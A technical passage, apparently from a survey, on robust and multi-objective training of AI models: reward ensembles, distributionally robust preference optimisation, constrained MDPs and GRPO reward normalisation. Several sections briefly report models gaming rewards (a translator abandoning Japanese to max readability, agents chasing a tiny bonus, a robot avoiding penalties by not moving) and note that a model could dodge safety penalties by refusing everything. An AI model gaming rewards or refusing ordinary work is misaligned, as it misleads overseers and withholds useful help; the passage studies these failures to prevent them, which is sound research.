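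### Uncertain rewards

If the developer learns the reward from human demonstrations or preferences, many reward functions may fit the data. BROIL, which Brown, Niekum and Petrik proposed in 2020, keeps a probability distribution over them. Let J(π, R) be the expected return of policy π under reward function R. BROIL maximises

(1 − w) × average of J(π, R) + w × CVaR of J(π, R),

where both terms are taken over reward functions. Here CVaR is the average return under the α share of reward functions that rate the policy lowest. A policy's return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so for small problems and a finite sample of reward functions, BROIL becomes a linear program.

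Suppose the demonstrators never crossed a patch of red ground, and crossing it raises the return by 5 before any penalty. Nine-tenths of the plausible reward functions have no penalty for crossing, and the rest have a penalty of 30. The average gain from crossing is 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 2, while the CVaR at level 0.1 is 5 − 30 = −25. BROIL avoids the patch once w, the weight on CVaR, exceeds 2/27, or about 0.07.

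For language models, developers usually replace a full distribution with an ensemble of several reward models trained separately on the same preferences. They can combine the models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The three rules score the following responses differently.

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
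|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Y | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Z | 12, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 7.2 | 6 | 4.3 |

Every model scores Z at least as high as Y, yet the variance penalty ranks Y above Z. This is incoherent as an attitude to risk, in the same way as the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It may still be a sensible defence against over-optimisation, because one unusually high score could well be the error that training would exploit.

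In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared these rules and found that the minimum and the variance penalty both reduced over-optimisation. Combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model, both prevented it during reinforcement learning without reducing performance. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble often make the same mistakes, and the ambiguity set does not cover errors that all five share.

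Taking the minimum over an ensemble for each response can also give a policy a lower average than any model in the ensemble does. Suppose two kinds of request are equally common. One reward model scores the policy's responses 10 on the first kind and 0 on the second, and the other model does the reverse. Each model gives the policy an average of 5, so its worst average is 5. But the minimum for each response is always 0, because it comes from whichever model gives the lower score. The drone's impossible wind is the same problem. BROIL avoids it by computing the whole policy's total under each reward function before considering the tail of lowest totals.

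### Reweighting preference data

The preferences may come from the wrong mix of people or prompts. In 2025, Zaiyan Xu and colleagues applied distributionally robust optimisation to DPO in two methods. KLDPO uses a KL ball and its exponential weights, while WDPO uses Wasserstein distance, which in practice adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. Both improved alignment when the preferences at test time differed from those in training. The same year, Mandal and colleagues made both reward-model training and DPO robust to a change in prompts. Their reward models became more accurate on average on unfamiliar datasets, most clearly on reasoning. WARDEN's KL reweighting of CAPO, from 2026, is a similar method.

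The obvious danger of giving high-loss pairs more weight is that some are mislabelled. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the labelled preference in one pair and 0.1 in another, the losses are about 0.11 and 2.30. At a temperature of 1, the KL weights favour the second pair by nine to one. That is right if the pair comes from a neglected group of users, but wrong if somebody clicked the wrong button. Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 for noisy labels, reverses the sign of the exponent and favours the first pair by the same ratio. Both methods are called distributionally robust, so a developer needs to check whether a method gives more weight to high-loss or low-loss pairs.

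### A worst-case objective with a worst-case constraint

A developer may want both good performance and safety in the worst case. A robust constrained Markov decision process expresses this as minimising f(π) subject to h(π) ≤ 0, where f(π) is the policy's highest expected cost over the ambiguity set and h(π) is its highest expected safety cost over that set, minus the budget. The usual Lagrangian approach is to minimise f + λh while adjusting the multiplier λ.

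With a single known environment, f + λh is the expected total of a combined cost, and for small problems gradient descent on the policy finds its minimum. In the robust version, the environment that is worst for performance may differ from the one that is worst for safety, so the sum may not be the cost of acting in any single environment. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proved in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) that gradient descent can then get stuck at a bad policy. In their example with two environments, the two gradients add up to the same number for every action, so the update doesn't change the policy even though a much better one exists. A slight change to the example makes the bad policy a strict local minimum. At γ = 0.9, with total costs of up to 10, the gap can be about 1.7, and gradient descent can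 get stuck even when λ has its ideal value.

A simplified case shows how. Let u and v be the probabilities that the agent takes a new action in two different states, and suppose that

worst-case performance cost = 0.5 + 0.3u − 0.2v − 0.5uv,

worst-case safety cost = 0.5 − 0.2u + 0.3v − 0.5uv.

With λ = 1, the two costs sum to 1 + 0.1(u + v) − uv. At u = v = 0, a small increase in either probability raises the sum, so gradient descent stays there, even though setting both to 1 would reduce each cost from 0.5 to 0.1.

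Kitamura and colleagues proposed to follow one gradient at a time, using what optimisers call the epigraph form.

1. Pick a threshold y for the performance cost, halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible.
2. Search for a policy that makes the larger of f(π) − y and h(π) as small as possible, at each step following only the gradient of whichever is larger.
3. If the result is zero or below, the threshold is achievable, so lower it. Otherwise raise it. Repeat with half the range.

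They presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for such problems. The guarantee was wrong, and they have withdrawn it in an erratum at the head of the paper. Their proof assumed that the minimum over a set of points stays the same when averages of those points are also allowed. In the erratum's counterexample, one player picks −1 or 1, and an opponent then picks any number from −1 to 1 to make the product as large as possible. The opponent can always get 1, unless the first player may also pick the average, 0, which makes the product 0 whatever the opponent picks.

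The simplified case shows the failure too. Let the threshold and the safety budget both be 0.3. At u = v = 0, each cost is 0.2 too high. Following the performance gradient raises v, which pushes the safety cost up by more than the performance cost comes down, and the next step, on the safety gradient, undoes the move. The search hovers near zero and wrongly concludes that 0.3 is out of reach. (A search that started with both probabilities above 0.1 would get out.)

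The erratum does not affect the example of cancelling gradients, and the experiments did not depend on the faulty proof. On randomly generated problems with five constraints, the epigraph method quickly found low-cost policies that met the constraints in all three settings, while the Lagrangian baselines failed to meet the constraints in some of them. The epigraph method may still be a useful heuristic.

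No algorithm is likely to restore the full guarantee. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (April 2026), Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues gave an unconstrained counterexample with three states, two actions and two environments. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but gradient descent starting at the first never moves further from it than about three times the step size. The counterexample also refutes similar claims in other researchers' work. They also proved that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the ambiguity set is a finite list of environments, even though any given policy can be evaluated efficiently. For robust constrained problems, deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard even if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, an assumption that makes the unconstrained problem solvable.

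The same paper identifies two conditions under which gradient descent does work, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state. One is that each policy has a single worst set of transition probabilities. The other is that one of a policy's worst-case environments gives every action at least as high a cost as the others do, so the same changes to the policy would help in all of them. The second condition holds for sets in which the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action. It is still an open question whether gradient descent works for every set in which the adversary chooses separately only for each state. The proven bound on the number of steps is far too large to be practical, since it grows with the 18th power of 1/(1 − γ).

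The first condition holds when only the costs or rewards are uncertain, because there is a single, known set of transitions. Kitamura and colleagues explain that environments that differ only in cost do not create these traps. A developer who is unsure what people want but knows how actions affect the world, as BROIL assumes, therefore has a much easier problem than one who is unsure of both.

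## How one term comes to dominate the other

A developer can give an average-case and a worst-case term equal weights and still train a model that improves on only one. The weights apply to losses or rewards, but each training step follows gradients. One term can dominate because its gradient is larger, the algorithm rescales rewards, the other term's gradient has vanished, the data contain errors, or the two gradients conflict. These causes need different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse.

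### Gradients of different lengths

Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient of its usefulness loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of its safety loss is (0, 10). With weights of 0.5 each, the combined gradient is (0.5, 5). A small gradient descent step with learning rate η lowers the usefulness loss by 0.5η and the safety loss by 50η. The safety gradient is only ten times as long, but the safety loss falls a hundred times as fast, because the step moves ten times as far in the safety direction and each unit of movement there lowers the loss ten times as much. If the weights sum to 1, usefulness would need a weight of about 0.91 to move the parameters as much as safety does, and about 0.99 for the two losses to fall at the same rate.

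In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured such gaps while training language models on several tasks sampled equally often. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the gradient on programming problems was up to 15 times that on mathematics. Among three mathematical tasks, simple arithmetic had a squared length up to 33 times that of the others. The model had almost stopped improving at arithmetic early in training, so a longer gradient did not mean that it had more left to learn.

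When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. They could not explain the differences by reward, response length or the size of the learning signal. Their tasks did not include a safety objective, but its gradient would be added in the same way.

One remedy is to rescale the gradients to equal lengths, as Stooke and colleagues did for reward and cost. But a term that is nearly satisfied should have a short gradient, and lengthening it mostly amplifies noise.

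A multiplier can create the imbalance during training. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) considers controllers that must never enter an unsafe state. If the penalty counts only violations, the multiplier λ can only rise, as in RePO. The safety gradient then grows with λ. If the combined gradient is divided by 1 + λ, as is usual, the task gradient shrinks instead, to 1% of its original length at λ = 99.

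So and Fan instead use the epigraph form, which Kitamura and colleagues later applied to robust constraints. This form subtracts a threshold from the task cost, so changing the threshold affects whether the cost or the constraint determines the step, but not the length of either gradient. The threshold is in the same units as the task cost, so a developer can estimate a sensible range for it. In simulations that included an F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables, So and Fan's controllers were at least as safe as those from existing methods and reached the goal stably from a much larger range of starting states. The units of the constraint still matter, because multiplying the constraint by ten makes its gradient ten times longer and makes the constraint determine the step more often.

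A large fixed penalty causes similar trouble in preference training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, subtract a constant C from the reward of every unsafe response and train directly on pairs ranked by helpfulness. Their loss depends on a ratio that contains the factor

exp(−C × (s_w − s_l)),

where s_w and s_l are 1 if the more helpful and less helpful responses, respectively, are unsafe, and 0 otherwise. If both responses have the same label, the factor is 1. If only one is unsafe, the factor at C = 30 is either about 10¹³ or its reciprocal, so the gradient for that pair can explode or vanish.

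One method gets most of the effect of a large C by editing the data. It swaps the preference order of a pair if the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, so that the model learns to prefer the safe one, and it drops the pair if both are unsafe. It then trains with a moderate C. In tests of C from 5 to 50 on a model with half a billion parameters, low values hardly improved safety, 30 gave the best balance, and values of 40 or more reduced helpfulness without improving safety. Even at 30, the formula gives some pairs a very large weight, so the optimiser's rescaling of gradients presumably helps keep training stable.

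The loss also has an exponent that controls the emphasis on pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. Raising the exponent from 0.2 to 0.6 or more made both helpfulness and safety collapse. A dominant safety term therefore doesn't guarantee a safe model, since the other pairs also help keep training stable.

### Rewards divided by their spread

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular reinforcement-learning method for language models because it needs no critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and computes an advantage for each:

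advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the reward is a sum of several rewards, the one that varies most within the group largely determines the advantages.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the second largely determines the advantage. The rewards' means have no effect, so checking that they are similar does not reveal this imbalance.

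They then trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
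| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. Normalising each reward before summing prevented this, and the resulting model slightly improved on both measures.

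A safety reward can have a much larger spread in dangerous situations than in ordinary ones. *ABot-N1* (2026) describes a robot navigation model whose safety penalty rises exponentially as the distance d between the robot's chosen point and a road, obstacle or other forbidden area shrinks. Inside the safety margin d_safe, the penalty is proportional to exp(β(d_safe − d)). Its slope is proportional to the same exponential, so the same small differences between sampled points produce larger differences in reward deeper inside the margin. With β at 2 per metre, moving the whole group one metre further in multiplies the standard deviation of the safety reward by about 7.4. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, which leaves little of the reward for heading to the right place.

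*ABot-N1* addresses this by selecting the training situations. It calculates how close to danger a group can be before the target reward's share of the variance becomes too small, and discards situations beyond that limit. It samples the rest in a 5:3:2 ratio, ordered from safe positions to the most dangerous. This protects the average-case term, but it removes the most extreme situations from a training stage partly meant to improve safety. A penalty that levels off would make it possible to keep them.

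The developers also had to prevent the system from avoiding the safety penalty by giving no target or by never moving. They balanced the sizes of the two rewards and added a large penalty for missing predictions. A language model can avoid a safety penalty in much the same way by refusing everything.

### When the main reward is tied

When every response in a group gets the same main reward, dividing by the spread cancels the coefficient on the bonus. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail and score 0, but one earns a bonus of 0.01 for something minor. The advantages are −0.58 for three attempts and 1.73 for the one with the bonus. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages, because the coefficient multiplies both the numerator and the denominator.

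Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this can ruin training. An agent did household tasks in a text simulator, earning 10 for success and a small reward for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. The prediction reward could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. Every run that kept both this reward and the usual division by the spread failed to learn the task. In the household simulator, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but hardly ever succeeded. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all gave success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division restored the success rate to that of training without the prediction reward.

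The same thing can happen when the model does well. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) analyses a method whose main reward is agreement with the majority answer. If all the responses agree, the coefficient of the auxiliary reward cancels exactly. If some disagree, the main reward also varies, and the coefficient usually matters. A slight preference for caution could therefore have full strength on every easy prompt that the model always answers equally well.

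The safety reward can also be tied. If all responses to a harmful prompt are equally unsafe, their safety advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about safety from them, much as tied failures prevented learning about success in the Guarded Maze. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies this kind of collapse as one of two typical failures in safety training with GRPO. Its method, Beacon, adds a safe reference response when the signal collapses. It also uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and penalises drift from the original model only on the harmless ones.

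### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within its group, adds the results using the chosen weights, and then normalises the total across the whole batch. Because the weights are applied after the normalisation within groups, a weight of 0.01 stays small even when the main reward is tied. The method also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, and the first response earns neither reward. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives advantages twice as large when the second response earns both rewards as when it earns one.

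On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly, compared with 76.3%. GRPO without the division had similar accuracy, 29.3%, but none of its responses had the correct format. This seems to contradict Wang's result, in which removing the division fixed the problem. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. The division amplifies the format reward in groups where correctness is tied. This helps when the smaller reward is worth learning but hurts when the model can exploit it.

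Multipliers make a shared denominator more troublesome, because they change during training. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if a program combines reward and cost before dividing, the effective weight on the normalised cost is

λ × (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the combined score).

Suppose one of eight responses breaks a rule and has a cost of 1, while the other seven have a cost of 0. The standard deviation of the cost is then about 0.33. If the reward has a standard deviation of 2 and both terms have a weight of 0.5, the reward's effective weight is about six times that of the cost. Raising a constraint's multiplier also changes the denominator, which changes the effective weights of the reward and every other constraint.

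Girgis and colleagues used GRPO to train a driving model with limits of 1% each on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. When they combined the rewards before normalising them, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero. The car still left the drivable area too often, while its progress along the route kept increasing. Normalising each reward separately raised the share of real scenes in which the car stayed within the area from 88.7% to 92.8%, still short of the 99% target. The car also made less progress. The overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.743 to 0.774 on the real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on synthetic scenes that test recovery. An ordinary Lagrangian method with a critic scored 0.737 and 0.536 respectively, so separate normalisation mainly brought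 GRPO up to that method's level.

The distortion can also favour safety. In a grid world with lava and a battery to keep charged, combining the rewards before normalising them pushed violations close to zero even though the multipliers stayed small, so the agent used almost none of the violations it was allowed. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots that follow language instructions, also normalises reward and cost separately before applying a multiplier.

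Giving each reward equal influence does not give safety priority. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents that act as caregivers, objects that GDPO treats safety as one reward among several. In its example, a conversation that scores 8 for reaching its goal but violates a safety rule could get a higher advantage than a safe conversation that scores 5. Separate normalisation can also hide how severe a violation is, because if only one response in a group has a cost, its normalised cost is the same whether the harm is trivial or catastrophic.

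Changing the weights may not be enough when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this change, accuracy under GDPO on a hard competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

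A safety designer could similarly reward helpfulness only when a response is safe. OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, is a smoother version of this. But such rewards can give a model nothing to learn from when violations are common. The driving score in Girgis and colleagues' experiment is zero after any serious violation, and a model trained with GRPO directly on that score got 0.612 on real scenes, down from 0.651 for the model it started from.

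### A worst group with no training loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains on the group of data with the highest average loss:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g.

The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, and the worst mixture always puts all its weight on one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this worst-case objective on data with misleading patterns. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can get good average accuracy by relying on the background, but it then misclassifies many of the waterbirds on land.

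A large network can also memorise those 56 images of waterbirds on land. Once it gives each correct label a probability of 0.999, its loss on the group is about 0.001 and the gradient is close to zero, so giving the group all the weight changes very little. The network may still misclassify new images of waterbirds on land, but the training loss doesn't measure those errors.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test data, in per cent, for ordinary average-loss training and for group DRO. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the rare group is blond men. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

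| Setting | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, the networks fitted nearly all their training data, and group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. But it gained 17 points on Waterbirds, so fitting the data does not always remove the benefit. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping early, left some training loss in every group. The two objectives then produced very different networks, and the ones trained on average loss did much worse on the rare group.

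The comparison within each row exaggerates the gain, since strong regularisation made average-loss training much worse on the rare groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. Compared with the best average-loss result on each dataset, group DRO with early stopping still raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. When both methods used early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was between half a point and three points lower.

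The remedy depends on the network. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty on large weights did not help, while early stopping did. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, since small groups tend to have larger gaps between training and test performance. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, that gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.013 to that of a group of 5,600, so training keeps reducing the small group's loss for longer.

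Later theory suggests that this is a general problem with reweighting. In 2022, Zhai and colleagues proved that for sufficiently wide networks that fit their training data, a broad class of reweighting methods, including several forms of DRO, produces essentially the same model as average-loss training. They also showed that regularisation too weak to affect the fit does not help. Training for many epochs on a safety set of a few hundred attacks could have the same problem. New attacks help because the model has not yet memorised the answers to them.

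### Mislabelled cases

Label noise causes the opposite problem, because the loss on a mislabelled example grows as the model improves. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.01, the loss on that example is 4.6. When the model becomes more confident in the true label and the wrong label's probability falls to 0.001, the loss rises to 6.9.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples. Ten are mislabelled and have a loss of 5, forty are correctly labelled but hard and have a loss of 1, and the other 950 have a loss of 0.1. The mislabelled examples have 1% of the weight in an ordinary average, 20% in CVaR at level 0.05, and all of it in CVaR at level 0.01. Log-sum-exp at a temperature of 1 gives them 56%. A developer who moves towards the worst case to make the model learn from the hard examples may train it mainly on the mislabelled ones.

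In 2021, Zhai and colleagues proposed DORO, which combines DRO with protection against outliers. It assumes that a share ε of the data is corrupt and minimises the lowest robust loss achievable by removing that share. In practice, DORO sorts each batch by loss, discards the highest ε share and applies CVaR or a chi-squared objective to the rest. With ε at 1% in the example, the ten mislabelled cases are discarded, and the hard ones have about 81% of the weight in the worst twentieth of the remaining cases. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, DORO improved the performance and stability of DRO.

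Nietert and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 to ambiguity sets based on Wasserstein distance, which allow for both small shifts in all the data and arbitrary corruption of a fraction of it. Dr. DPO is a more gradual counterpart for preference data.

All these methods rely on a guess about which high losses are errors. If 1% of labels are wrong and a real catastrophe occurs in one case in 10,000, discarding the top 1% may well discard the catastrophe too. For safety data, it is probably better to use the ranking to choose examples for people to check, so that they can correct the wrong labels and keep the real failures in training. Averaging within groups also limits the influence of a single error, although six wrong labels are still more than a tenth of a group of 56 images.

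### Gradients that conflict

Now suppose the usefulness gradient is still (1, 0) but the safety gradient is (−6, 8), which again has a length of 10. The two gradients point partly in opposite directions, with a dot product of −6. Their average is (−2.5, 4), and a step against it raises the usefulness loss.

PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the gradients only when their dot product is negative. It removes from each one the part that points against the other:

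u′ = u − (u·s / s·s) × s and s′ = s − (u·s / u·u) × u.

In the example, u′ is (0.64, 0.48) and s′ is (0, 8). Multiple-gradient descent, which Sener and Koltun applied to deep networks in 2018, finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. If that vector mixes both gradients, a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate.

The table compares the methods, with PCGrad's sum halved so that every row is on a similar scale. The last column gives the weight that would produce the same direction in an ordinary weighted sum.

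| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in usefulness loss, per unit of η | Fall in safety loss, per unit of η | Weight on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even average | (−2.50, 4.00) | −2.50 | 47.0 | 0.50 |
| PCGrad | (0.32, 4.24) | 0.32 | 32.0 | 0.87 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.57, 0.50) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Tuned weighted sum | (0.30, 0.80) | 0.30 | 4.6 | 0.90 |

PCGrad removes the conflict but not the difference in scale, so the safety loss still falls 100 times as fast. Multiple-gradient descent removes both, but its step can never be longer than the shortest gradient. This could be a serious weakness in safety fine-tuning, because a model that is already close to its best usefulness has a short usefulness gradient, and training would hardly change it even if it were very unsafe.

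All the directions in the table are weighted sums of the original gradients. Any weight on usefulness between about 0.86 and 0.94 lowers both losses here, so a developer who tunes a fixed weight may do as well as one who recomputes it at every step. In 2022, Kurin et al. and Xin et al. each tested this on standard multi-task problems and found that special optimisers did not outperform plain or tuned sums when all the methods had comparable tuning and regularisation. The special optimisers also need a separate gradient for each objective, which takes extra computation and memory.

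Those experiments did not involve safety training, where the gradients may conflict more and change faster. Wu and colleagues suggest building on such methods to correct the imbalance they found in language models, but the only gradient-based adjustment they tested changed how tasks were sampled. For now, a weighted sum with tuned weights is the sensible baseline.

If the gradients are exactly opposite, both special methods produce a step of zero. No small step can improve one objective without worsening the other, and the developer has to decide which matters more. But a zero step does not prove that the model is on the Pareto front. In the robust constrained problems of the previous section, the gradients cancelled even though a much better policy existed further away.

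### What to log

The total loss can fall smoothly in all these cases, so a developer needs separate measurements for each term. Most of these measurements take little computation if run on one batch every few hundred steps.

| Cause | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Length of each term's gradient after applying its weight | One is many times longer for most of training |
| Normalisation | Each reward's standard deviation within groups, its effective weight, and the share of groups where the main reward is tied | The effective weights differ greatly from the chosen ones, or ties are common |
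| Vanishing | Training and held-out loss for each group | Training loss is near zero in every group, but held-out loss is high in one |
| Noise | The examples with the most weight, for a person to read | Many have wrong labels or faulty scores |
| Direction | Cosine of the angle between the gradients, and the change in each loss after a step | The cosine stays negative and one loss keeps rising |

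Wang based an early-warning rule on how much the small reward varied within groups. In a held-out set of runs, it flagged all three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Wang's programs logged only batch averages of the rewards, which were not enough to measure how much each reward contributed to the spread. Developers have to log standard deviations from the start, since they can't recover them from averages.
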